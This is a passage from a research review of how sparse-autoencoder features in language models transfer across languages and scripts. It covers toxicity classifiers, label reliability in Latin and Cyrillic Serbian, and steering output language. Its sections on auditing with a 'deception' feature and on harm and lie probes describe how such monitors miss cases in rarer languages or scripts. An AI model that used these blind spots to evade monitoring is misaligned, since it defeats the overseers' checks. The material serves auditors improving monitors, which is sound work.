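It is unclear how a dictionary could learn a feature for Thai from European text, but that text may have included some Thai. Web pages sorted by their main language often contain scraps of others, such as names and quotations, and a small share of several million documents is still a lot of text. A feature may also be broader than the test can detect. For example, a feature that fires on the Devanagari script would count as a Hindi feature here, because none of the other 14 languages uses that script.

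To see what these features do, Andrylie and colleagues steered the model away from all of a language's features at once, at every layer. They measured the change in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so a rise means worse predictions. When they subtracted each feature's direction at a tenth of its highest observed activation, they found the following:

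| Features suppressed | Normal perplexity | Rise in that language | Largest rise in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 16.1 | 100.8 | 10.7 (Turkish) |
| Korean | 40.3 | 103.1 | 3.7 (Turkish) |
| Hindi | 9.9 | 20.8 | 27.4 (Turkish) |
| Chinese | 49.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 (Korean) |
| German | 24.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 (Turkish) |
| Russian | 20.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 (Korean) |
| English | 40.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 (Vietnamese) |

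Suppressing the Thai features raised perplexity on Thai about sevenfold, and suppressing the Korean features raised it more than threefold on Korean, with little effect on other languages in either case. Suppressing the Hindi features tripled perplexity on Hindi, but also raised it by more than 40% on Turkish, Chinese and Korean. Russian has 26 features in this dictionary, twice as many as German, yet suppressing them had almost no effect. The number of features for a language is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on them.

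The damage is also less confined to one language on other tasks. The researchers tested the model on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. At twice the strength used in the table, suppressing the Japanese features cut accuracy from 60% to 52% on the Japanese puzzles and from 81% to 52% on the English ones. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers suppressed the features only in layers 3 to 13.

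### Why the training languages have fewer features

Oddly, the five languages in the training text had fewer language-specific features than the other ten. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that a more balanced mix of languages would spread these features more evenly. They also think English features may be finer-grained and so fire too seldom to pass the test. In the last layer, for example, one English feature fires mainly on conversation and storytelling, and another on the structure of formal writing.

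If this is right, a high count of features that fire on at least 10% of a language's tokens may be a sign of poor coverage. A dictionary trained on plenty of German text can learn separate features for many German constructions, each of which fires too rarely to be counted. If the training data includes little Thai, the dictionary may learn a few broad features that fire on almost any Thai sentence, and these would be counted.

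The researchers' automatic labelling linked two Korean features to King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet, a Thai feature to the word "Thailand", and a Hindi feature to Pakistan. The labels come from the passages where a feature fires most strongly, but a feature that fires on more than a tenth of all Korean tokens can't be specific to King Sejong. The two Korean features are probably general Korean features that peak on one topic, so they are weak evidence that the dictionary learned Korean history without Korean training text. The method also excludes rare concepts from the start, and whether a feature's label holds in another language is a separate problem.

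Other features combine things that seem unrelated. One that fires mainly on Japanese is also strongly active on fragments of Bulgarian words, and one for Turkish also fires on verb endings in Romance languages. The model may represent something that each pair has in common, or the dictionary may have had too few examples of these languages to learn separate features.

The features are still useful for telling languages apart. Andrylie and colleagues could identify a text's language nearly as well as fastText, a standard tool for the job, by counting which language's features fired most often. In one error, the method classified a German sentence about the Russian chess player Olga Girya as Russian. The sentence included her name in Cyrillic, and the dictionary has twice as many Russian features as German ones, which may have contributed to the error.

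Gemma Scope, also trained mainly on English, gave similar results. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* found language-specific features for English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese in Gemma 2 2B. It presents this as evidence against an English-centred model, though a model with a strong English bias would need such features too.

### Can features detect toxic text in another language?

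Someone who monitors a model needs to know whether features that reveal a problem in English also reveal it in other languages. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested this on toxic text in English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and recorded which Gemma Scope features were active in each. Then they trained a classifier to separate toxic from harmless texts using only those features.

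They compared classifiers trained on English examples with classifiers trained on examples in the test language. They call the second approach "native SAE training", but both kinds of classifier used the same dictionary and differed only in their training examples. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of toxic texts a classifier finds with the share of the texts it flags that are actually toxic. A perfect classifier scores 1. The last column compares the 20 most useful features in English with the 20 most useful in the test language.

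| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the test language | Overlap of top 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 |

Judging by the right-hand F1 scores, the dictionary has features that can separate toxic from harmless text in all four languages, though less well in Chinese. The English classifier does much worse and is of little use in Chinese. Only about two of the 20 most useful features are the same in Chinese and English, an overlap of 0.061.

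The classifier's uneven results across languages may come more from differences between the data sets than from toxicity having different features in each language. German is more closely related to English than Russian is, yet the English classifier works far better on Russian. Translating the texts into English barely changed the scores, which were 0.708 for German and 0.593 for Chinese after translation. If the problem were how the dictionary handles German or Chinese text, translation should have helped. More likely, the people who collected and labelled the examples for each language were looking at different kinds of abuse. Translation may also tone down insults.

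Gallifant and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's raw activations. In the middle layer they studied, these classifiers scored 0.792 on average, and those trained on features scored 0.794, so the dictionary seems to lose little that matters for this task. The comparison slightly favours the features, because the researchers summed them over the whole text but took the raw activations only from the last token. Averaging over languages could also hide a loss in one language.

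An auditor who has found a short list of features for toxicity in English can't assume that the same list will work in Chinese. The dictionary may well contain suitable features, but finding them takes labelled Chinese examples, which don't exist for concepts nobody has thought to look for.

### Features that also fire on images

The idea that a dictionary can work on input unlike its training text goes back to at least 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The paper described dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main commercial models. A 2026 version by Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues describes the features as multilingual and says they also fire on images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text.

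The images are in some ways stronger evidence than the other languages. A dictionary trained without images can't have learned a separate feature for pictures of a thing, so if one feature fires on both the picture and the words, the model itself must use similar directions for them. A feature that fires in both English and Russian is less informative, unless the dictionary's training text contained no Russian.

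A feature learned from text can also transfer to images but have a misleading label. Gallifant and colleagues applied a text-trained dictionary to a model that combines Gemma with image input. A feature labelled as being about ocean animals and their habitats fired on 77 of 100 pictures of dolphins, making it one of the features that fired most often on them. But a feature labelled as being about cloud computing fired on 89 of 100 pictures of clouds. The dictionary presumably learned a direction for the word "cloud" from text in which it mostly referred to computers.

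### Why an English-trained dictionary can overstate sharing

Much of the evidence that languages share features comes from counting features in a dictionary. This is a problem if the dictionary has few features for anything outside English, because whatever it has no feature for ends up in the reconstruction error and isn't counted for any language.

Suppose that a model represents tense with 20 directions that English and Chinese share, 10 that only English uses and 10 that only Chinese uses. The true overlap is 20 out of 40, or 50%. A dictionary trained mostly on English might learn all the shared and English-only directions, because they are common in English text, but only two of the Chinese-only ones. The measured overlap would then be 20 out of 32, or about 63%. The fewer Chinese-only directions the dictionary learns, the more it overstates the overlap.

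Brinkmann and colleagues compared fixed-length lists of the 32 most influential features, which makes it harder to predict how missing features affect the overlap between languages. If a Chinese feature is missing from the dictionary, the next most influential feature takes its place on the list, and that one may or may not be shared with English. In their data, the dictionary reconstructs Chinese markedly less well than English, which is consistent with missing Chinese features. But loss recovered measures only how much is missing, not whether the missing part is Chinese grammar, rare characters or something else.

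A dictionary can also understate how much a model shares across languages. If it was trained on a great deal of English text, it may split one shared concept into several English-specific features, none of which fires on Chinese. Or a shared direction may be slightly weaker in Chinese and fall just below the threshold at which its feature fires. So if the measured overlap is 50%, the true overlap could be higher or lower, although missing features for other languages are a good reason to suspect that it is lower. The transcoder study reduced this problem by training its tools on equal amounts of each language.

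Weak activations in other languages may also come from the model rather than the dictionary. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that dictionary features were less active in languages with less training text, although the languages were well aligned where tokens enter the model. It suggests that the model represents these languages less well, because it also scores lower in them on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* similarly links poor results in Arabic to sparse feature activation and to a tokenizer that breaks Arabic words into fragments.

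The test results don't show whether the weakness is in the model or the dictionary, because a language that is rare in the model's training text is usually rare in the dictionary's too. Either could therefore produce weak features and poor test scores in the same languages. Loss recovered separates the two somewhat better because it compares the model's error with and without the dictionary. A model that is bad at Turkish has a high error in both cases, so its weakness partly cancels out. The lower loss recovered for Turkish and Chinese therefore suggests that at least some of the shortfall comes from the dictionary.

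The formula that Brinkmann and colleagues used to estimate a feature's effect on a probe works just as well for the reconstruction error as a whole. If the error had much more influence on a Chinese tense probe than on an English one, the dictionary would be missing part of how the model handles Chinese tense, no matter how many of its features the two languages shared. This check is needed even when the overall reconstruction is good, as the failed attempts to switch Gemma's output to English with dictionary features showed.

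## Does a feature keep its meaning in another language?

Even if a dictionary has a feature for a concept, that feature can be misleading in another language. It may fail to activate when the concept appears, or it may activate on something else. Someone who knows the feature only by its label would not notice either error.

Most labels come from a language model, which reads the passages where a feature fires most strongly and writes a short description, such as "musical instruments". Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, offers many of these labels, and researchers use them to look up concepts. But because a label summarises only the strongest examples, it does not show how the feature responds in languages missing from those examples.

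### One language in two alphabets

A Thai sentence differs from its English translation in script, vocabulary and grammar, so if a feature fires only on the English version, any of these could be the reason. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) isolates the effect of script by using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning. Both alphabets are in everyday use, so neither version is artificial text that the model would rarely have seen.

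Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian from a collection of professional translations. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded the English sentences and translated the new versions, and native speakers checked and corrected the results. Karne also paired every sentence with an unrelated one of similar length. Karne then ran all the texts through Gemma-3-27B and used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with 16,384 features to find which features fired on the last token of each text.

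Karne compared texts using the same overlap measure as Brinkmann and colleagues. Changing only the alphabet of a Serbian sentence left an average overlap of 0.73. Rewording an English sentence left 0.63, and translating a sentence from Serbian to Russian left 0.50. An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, which share only their meaning, overlapped by 0.39, compared with 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. The overlap for shared meaning peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

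Brinkmann and colleagues had found grammar features that many languages share, and these results suggest that languages share content features too. Llama-3.1-8B, tested with dictionaries from a different research group, showed a similar pattern with lower overlaps.

### The same sentence, without the feature

Overlap describes whole sets of features. To test individual labels, Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its reworded Russian translation. Each feature's Neuronpedia label also had to describe a topic or meaning rather than a script or language. If the label is right, the feature should also fire on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often the features failed to fire on those versions, at the four layers for which Neuronpedia has labels.

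| Layer (of 62) | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian sentences about four times as often as reworded English ones (30.1% against 7.3%, averaging the two alphabets). At layer 16, the ratio was only 1.4. One feature, labelled "Olympic athletes", fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

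The features are still useful in Serbian. At layer 53, they fired on about 70% of the Serbian versions and only about 4% of unrelated Serbian sentences. They did much worse in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model Karne tested. At the deepest layer tested in that model, they missed 54% of Serbian sentences, compared with 6% of reworded English ones.

Karne cautions that the gaps between Serbian and the other two languages are upper bounds, because every feature in the test had already fired on an English version and a Russian version of the sentence, but none had to fire on Serbian. The reworded English text also keeps the names, numbers and technical terms of the English original, so a feature that reacts partly to those details is more likely to fire on the reworded text too. If Karne had instead chosen features that fire on Serbian and Russian, English would probably have had more misses. The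 comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem, because neither Serbian version was used to choose the features.

Some of the misses are also not failures to detect the labelled concept. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" missed a Serbian sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In such cases, the label captures only part of what the feature responds to, which is why the feature fired on the English and Russian versions even though they also lack the labelled concept. The percentages are rough because Karne was the only judge and could see which alphabet each miss came from.

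### Why would the alphabet matter?

A Serbian sentence means the same thing in Cyrillic and Latin script, so its meaning can't explain a difference in results between the two versions. One possible cause is tokenization, since Gemma splits Cyrillic Serbian into about 2.3 tokens per word and Latin Serbian into about 2.0. But Karne found that the difference in token counts explained only about 3% of the variation in how much the two versions' features overlapped. Tokenization is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though Karne ran this check on the overlap and not on the misses.

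The more likely cause is how much of each kind of text the model was trained on. In recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a large web archive, 40–45% of pages are in English, 6–7% in Russian and less than 0.3% in Serbian. By one 2016 estimate, about 70% of Serbian usage is in the Latin alphabet. The misses follow the same order, from English through Russian and Latin Serbian to Cyrillic Serbian. With only four kinds of text, this pattern is suggestive at best.

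Dictionaries trained on the model's own mix of languages, like those in Gemma Scope 2, may still have features that work better in some languages than in others. Features from an English-trained dictionary might miss more often, but Karne did not test one.

### When a feature fires too weakly

A feature that activates in one language can fail to activate in another, even if the model represents the concept in much the same way in both. In a JumpReLU dictionary, such as those in Gemma Scope 2, this happens whenever the feature's strength is below its threshold.

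Suppose a feature for deception has a threshold of 3. An English text about deception gives it a strength of 5, so the dictionary outputs 5. The Serbian translation gives it half that strength, 2.5, so the dictionary outputs 0, the same value as for a text about gardening. A TopK dictionary has no fixed threshold, but it can also output 0 if enough other features are stronger on the Serbian text.

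In Karne's data from layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, the median active feature fired at 1.67 times its threshold, so its strength would have to fall by 40% to stop it firing. About 12% of active features were within 10% of their threshold, where a much smaller drop would be enough.

*Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* gives the best estimate of how much feature activations drop in some languages. It took English phrases that strongly activated features in Gemma-2-2B, translated them into nine languages, which produced about six million phrases, and compared the average activations. At layer 6, where the gap was largest, activations in Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi were 26% lower than in Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian. At layer 25, they were 20% lower.

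If every feature's activation in Karne's model fell by 20–26%, features below roughly 1.25 to 1.36 times their threshold would stop firing. That would be more than 12% but fewer than half of the active features, a range that includes the miss rates for Serbian. The two studies used different models and languages, so this shows only that weak firing could plausibly explain many of the misses.

The 20–26% figure may partly reflect bad translations, because the researchers used machine translation, which tends to be worse for languages like Malayalam. A bad translation would lower the activations even if the model handled Malayalam perfectly. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show whether most features fire a little more weakly or a few stop firing altogether. The comparison leaves out English, so the gap between these languages and English could be larger.

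*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of individual features that fire more weakly in Korean than in English. In Gemma-2-9B, one feature peaked at 63.6 in English solutions to mathematics problems and at 28.0 in Korean ones, where the peak fell on the Korean word for "need". It was one of 28 features studied for this pair of languages. Of these, 25 fired in both languages, usually more weakly in Korean, and the other three fired on the English words "of", "the" and "to".

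### Does strengthening the features help?

If weak features hold back a model's reasoning in Korean, making them stronger should improve it. Song and colleagues looked for problems that the model solved in English but not in Korean. They listed the features that were the strongest on some token of the English solutions but on no token of the failed Korean ones. They dropped the most common half of these, which mostly reflected general writing habits, and the rarest tenth. While the model worked in Korean, they added the remaining features' directions to its activations, each in proportion to how much stronger the feature was in correct English solutions than in correct Korean ones.

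In Gemma-2-9B, this closed an average of 25–33% of the accuracy gap between the weaker languages and English or Spanish on two mathematics benchmarks. The model usually kept answering in the weaker language. On the harder benchmark, accuracy in Korean rose from 49.2% to 52.4%, compared with 56.9% in English.

The evidence that these particular features are responsible is mixed. The Korean gain amounts to ten more correct answers out of 311. Steering with random features lowered accuracy in Thai and Korean, but in Vietnamese it raised accuracy slightly more than steering with the selected features did (52.3% against 51.8%). Suppressing the selected features while the model worked in English is a better test. This cut accuracy to between 50% and 54%, whereas suppressing random features left it at about 55%. The model seems to use the selected features in English, although the researchers chose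 them using the benchmark's answers.

The study that measured the activation gap also tested a different remedy, which was to train Gemma-2-2B further so that its activations in other languages moved closer to the English ones. Malayalam activations at layer 20 rose by 88%, but accuracy on a set of science questions in Malayalam rose by only 1.4 percentage points. Weak activations are therefore probably only a small part of why the model does badly in Malayalam. They still matter to a person reading the features, because a feature that has fallen below its threshold does not show up, whether or not the model's answers suffer.

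### Features that look shared but can't be swapped

A feature that fires in two languages may still have a different function in each. Bogdanov and Huang tested this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) by swapping feature values between languages. They gave five small models school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only the problems that a model solved in all six. They then trained dictionaries with 128 active features per token on the models' written solutions.

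For each pair of solutions to the same problem, the researchers found the features that were active in both languages. They replaced those features' values in one language with the values from the other, left the rest of the activation unchanged (including the reconstruction error), and ran the remaining layers. If a feature has the same function in both languages, the swap should make little difference. They checked whether it changed the model's most probable next token at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. The ranges in the table are across layers.

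| Model | Active features shared by two languages | Swaps that changed the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 18–63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 17–36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 13–38% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 5–13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 9–18% |

Gemma shares by far the most features, yet at one layer swapping their values changed the next token in 63% of cases. A swap in Gemma replaces about 114 of the 128 active features, while one in Llama replaces about seven, so a swap in Gemma disrupts the output more. The high rate therefore doesn't mean that Gemma's features are the least interchangeable.

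The test also lacks an important comparison, a swap of values between two differently worded English solutions to the same problem. When Bogdanov and Huang swapped values within a single language, they used the same solution twice, so nothing could change. Swapping between different wordings might also change the next token often, in which case the cause would be the wording and not the language.

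Gemma's high overlap may not reflect shared reasoning either. At layer 21, values from a different problem caused no more disruption than values from the same problem, while randomly shuffled values caused about seven times as much disruption. The shared features there seem to carry something common to most solutions. Many of the most consistently shared features across the models fired on the punctuation at the end of an answer or on the verb that introduces the answer, such as "is" in English and "ist" in German.

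The swap results also warrant caution because Bogdanov and Huang trained the dictionaries on rescaled activations but ran the swaps at the original scale. When they repeated the swaps with matching scales at a few layers, the conclusions held for Qwen but reversed for three of the four Llama and Phi layers. The check produced no valid swaps for Gemma.

Those conclusions concern a second kind of dictionary, the geometry-invariant autoencoder, which the researchers designed to make languages look alike. Its loss has an extra term:

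L = L_reconstruction + L_contrast

The contrast term is small when activations from the same problem produce similar features, whatever the language, and activations from different problems produce different ones. Adding the term made the features of different languages more similar at nearly every layer. But swapping a shared feature became less disruptive at only 39 of the 78 layers: all 25 in the two Qwen models, seven each in Llama and Phi, and none in Gemma. In Gemma, the disruption per swapped feature more than doubled on average. Evidently, a dictionary can make the features of two languages more similar without finding features that do the same job in both.

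### Relying on a feature labelled "deception"

An auditor might use a feature labelled "deception" to monitor conversations in Serbian when nobody has checked the label outside English. If the feature doesn't activate, Karne's miss rates give a rough idea of how confident the auditor can be that the conversation contains no deception.

Suppose that one conversation in ten involves deception, that the feature never fires on honest ones, and that it misses deception as often as the features at layer 53 missed their content. When the feature didn't fire, the chance of deception would fall from 10% to about 0.8% in English and about 3.2% in Serbian. The real figures could be better or worse, since Karne's sentences came from news, travel guides and children's textbooks, and none of the tests was about models that deceive.

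Some evidence on deception is encouraging. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a probe on a model's activations while the model told lies in English about simple facts. The probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. But the lies followed a shared role-play template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template rather than the lying. All four languages are also widely used, and a monitor is more likely to fail in rarer ones.

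Research on harmful requests covers more languages, but it also mostly uses probes or single directions instead of dictionary features. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, computed a direction for harmfulness from ten widely used languages and applied it to 13 others. The direction still separated harmful from harmless requests well in most of them. In the least-resourced languages, however, harmful requests scored lower overall, so a threshold set on the widely used languages could miss many of them. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold.

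*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes a more extreme case in detectors of made-up answers. In Urdu, correct and made-up answers were almost perfectly separable, but a threshold set on English would have had almost zero accuracy on them.

Resetting the threshold doesn't help if a probe separates harmful from harmless requests poorly. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because the harmless requests looked nothing like the harmful ones. They trained a probe on English and tested it in other languages with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Their score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching to these harder requests lowered the score only from 1.00 to 0.99 in French,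 but from 0.99 to 0.79 in Swahili and from 0.98 to 0.56 in Amharic. Poor machine translation may explain some of the drop in Amharic, but it is a less likely explanation for Telugu, where the score fell to 0.79 although the translations were about as good as the Vietnamese ones, which scored 0.98.

Dictionary features for harmfulness may transfer less well than these probes. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) found the five features at each layer that best predicted a harmful response, separately for each of eight languages. In the late layers, where these features were most predictive, the English list shared very little with the others. Its overlap with any other language was at most 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.04 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-7B, while the Arabic and Russian lists in Qwen overlapped by 0.52. Small changes in ranking can alter a list of only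 five features, but an auditor who took the best English features from these models would still have had few of the best ones for any other language.

The type of text can also change what a feature detects, even within one language. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 features that detect whether a question can be answered. On new kinds of questions, the features' accuracy ranged from near chance to better than that of probes. A label that holds for Serbian news may therefore fail on Serbian chat.

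Better labelling would help somewhat. Andrylie and colleagues drew the example passages for their labels from text in 15 languages. GPT-4.1 wrote each label from a feature's 40 strongest examples, and the researchers then tested whether the label could be used to predict where the feature would fire. This cost about $50 for 540 features, nearly all of it for the testing, so a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $1,500 at the same rate. But if a feature fires most strongly in English, its 40 strongest examples may all be English even when the text covers 15 languages. A labeller would need to take examples from each language separately and report the languages in which the feature is weak.

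Before relying on the "deception" feature, the auditor should test it on Serbian examples in both alphabets, including honest statements that resemble the deceptive ones. The auditor should record the feature's strength before the threshold is applied, as well as whether it fires. If deceptive texts score 2.5 and honest ones score 0.5, a lower threshold for Serbian would solve the problem. If the scores are the same, the auditor needs a different feature, and the dictionary may not have one.

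## What changes when the dictionary is trained on many languages?

If a dictionary has no feature that fires on deception in Serbian, training a new dictionary on text that includes Serbian might help, but few researchers have tested how much. In the best comparison so far, dictionaries trained on 21 languages worked somewhat better for steering translations than dictionaries trained only on English. The comparison did not test whether they cover more concepts. A drawback of adding languages is that they all have to share a fixed number of features.

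### The training text of public dictionaries

Training dictionaries for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing power. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report in *Gemma Scope* (2024) that theirs took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Many researchers therefore use publicly released dictionaries, whose developers have already chosen the training text. He, Shu and colleagues trained *Llama Scope* (2024) on SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books and scientific papers. Alibaba's Qwen team describes the training text for *Qwen-Scope* (2026) only as "in-house pretraining data".

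| Dictionaries | Model | Training text | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | SlimPajama | Mostly English |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Text like that used to train the first Gemma models | Mostly English |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Text like that used to train Gemma 3 | More multilingual than for Gemma 2 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | In-house training text | Not stated |
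| EleutherAI's set | Llama 3.2 1B | RedPajama v2 | 74% English, the rest German, Spanish, French and Italian |

Google described the training text of the first Gemma models as "primarily-English", but *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates from the models' vocabulary that 28.4% of it was in other languages. Gemma took its vocabulary from Google's Gemini models, so this indirect estimate may describe Gemini's text better than Gemma's. If it is even roughly right for Gemma, more than a billion of the 4 to 16 billion tokens used to train each Gemma Scope dictionary were in languages other than English.

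According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google added more text in other languages to Gemma 3's training data, including parallel text (the same passage in two languages), and took steps to correct the imbalance between languages. Gemma Scope 2 is therefore the public set closest to a multilingual dictionary with a documented source.

Qwen-Scope may also have been trained on many languages, judging by two of its features. One fired when a Qwen model slipped into Chinese in the middle of an English answer, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. The other, for classical Chinese, made the model continue a modern story in the classical style. A dictionary probably needs a lot of Chinese text to separate classical Chinese from Chinese in general.

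### Matched dictionaries in one language and in 21

The public sets differ in model, size and training method as well as in language, so comparing them can't show what the languages contribute. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) changes only the languages and keeps the total amount of text, the number of features and all the training settings the same. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers trained one set of JumpReLU dictionaries on English Wikipedia and another on equal amounts of Wikipedia text from each of 21 languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Maltese and Tibetan.

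The paper reports 2.1 billion tokens of text, but training ran for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 123 million tokens. The appendix also gives the smaller figure, so the larger one may be the size of the collection the researchers drew from. The difference matters for the multilingual dictionaries because they were trained on about 6 million tokens per language instead of 100 million.

Training on 123 million tokens is probably enough for reconstructing ordinary text. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained dictionaries on a middle layer of the same Llama model. With about 32,000 features, the size that Al Ghussin and colleagues used for Llama, reconstruction improved little after 40 to 80 million different activations. A dictionary trained on 128 million tokens explained 66% of the variance in the activations, and one trained ten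 times as long explained 68%. But these figures are averages over web text, so they don't show that 6 million tokens of Tibetan are enough to learn what is particular to Tibetan.

### Steering a translation into another language

The researchers compared the dictionaries by using them to change a model's output language. For each language, they averaged the feature values over text in that language and subtracted the average over the other 20 languages. They then added this difference, w, to the feature values while the model was running, and converted the result back into an activation. They also added back the reconstruction error, so the whole procedure amounts to

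h ← h + α D w

where D is the decoder matrix and α sets the strength. D w is the difference between the dictionary's average reconstruction of the target language and its average reconstruction of the others.

The researchers tested steering that conflicted with the prompt. In one example, the prompt asked in Chinese for a translation of an English sentence, but the researchers steered the model toward Russian, and it wrote a good Russian translation. They repeated this for every pair of the 20 languages other than English, with about 1,000 sentences each. They also had the models summarise 108 English articles in Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi or Turkish.

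To choose the layers for steering, the researchers looked for a balance between what languages share and what separates them. At each layer, they computed one vector per language, its average activation minus the average for the other languages. They correlated the 21 vectors with one another and calculated the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix, from the largest, λ₁, to the smallest:

multilinguality = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₂₁)

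separability = 1 − multilinguality

Multilinguality is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and 1/21 if they are uncorrelated. The researchers take a high value to mean that languages share a lot of structure, and they recommend steering where the two scores are equal. This rule gives layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and layers 13 to 15 in Llama. Of the five layers they tested in each model, layer 14 in Gemma and layer 15 in Llama did give the best translations with both kinds of dictionary.

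The rule seems useful, but its name for the first score is misleading. Subtracting the average of the other languages removes anything that all 21 have in common, so the score can't measure it. A high score means only that the languages differ mainly along one line, which might separate those written in the Latin alphabet from the rest. The second score is what remains of the first, so it adds no information.

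### Small and uneven gains

The table shows the results at the recommended layers, with the English-only dictionary first and the multilingual one second. COMET estimates how well a translation preserves the meaning, and LaSE does something similar for summaries. Higher scores are better for both.

| Model and layer | Translations in the right language | COMET | Summaries in the right language | LaSE |
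|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 14 | 52.2% → 54.4% | 73.2 → 73.6 | 42.9% → 48.3% | 15.8 → 16.6 |
| Gemma, 23 | 21.7% → 24.3% | 55.3 → 58.2 | 10.8% → 11.8% | 11.3 → 12.4 |
| Llama, 13 | 62.1% → 58.2% | 60.4 → 66.3 | 59.3% → 66.3% | 27.5 → 24.9 |
| Llama, 15 | 60.9% → 57.0% | 71.6 → 73.3 | 44.5% → 30.5% | 27.2 → 30.5 |

In Gemma, the multilingual dictionary was better on every measure in the table, but mostly by a small margin. In Llama, it improved the translations more but produced the right language less often, and its summaries were better on one measure and worse on the other at both layers. A second measure of translation quality, overlap with a reference translation, rose from 12.2 to 16.1 at layer 13 in Llama and hardly changed at layer 14 in Gemma. These results fit poorly with Al Ghussin and colleagues' description of the gains as larger for Gemma and smaller but consistent for Llama.

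The paper's description also rests partly on a comparison with the public dictionaries, where the gains are much larger. Training on more languages accounts for little of those gains. At layer 14 in Gemma, replacing Gemma Scope, which is also mostly English, with the new English-only dictionary raised the COMET score from 61.8 to 73.2. The multilingual dictionary scored 73.6.

Llama Scope did far worse, putting fewer than 1% of translations into the right language at layer 15. The researchers attribute this to its mostly English training text combined with its design choices. But their own English-only dictionary reached 61% at the same layer, so English text can't be the main reason. They also used the same steering strength for every dictionary of a given model (5 for Llama, 100 for Gemma), which may have suited some dictionaries better than others.

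A small difference between the matched dictionaries, such as half a point, could easily be chance, because the researchers trained only one set of each kind per model, and dictionaries trained from different random starting points learn partly different features. The rise of almost six COMET points at layer 13 in Llama is more convincing, especially since the score also rose at the other three recommended settings.

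### Why better steering doesn't mean better coverage

The steering formula uses all the features at once. If a dictionary rebuilt every activation perfectly, D w would equal the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of text, whatever the individual features were. A dictionary could therefore steer well even if none of its features had a clear meaning. The test measures how well a dictionary preserves the average difference between languages, and a concept as rare as hanami has almost no effect on an average over all tokens.

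The multilingual training text included every language in the test, so the results don't show whether training on 21 languages helps with a 22nd. They also don't show what the dictionary lost in English, because the researchers never steered toward English or checked for rare English concepts. For someone auditing a model, either result would matter more than control of the output language.

Training a dictionary on multilingual text does not guarantee that its features can control even the output language. *Language Defaults Before Content* reports failed attempts to switch Gemma 3 to English with Gemma Scope 2 features.

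### Dictionaries for a model built for more than 70 languages

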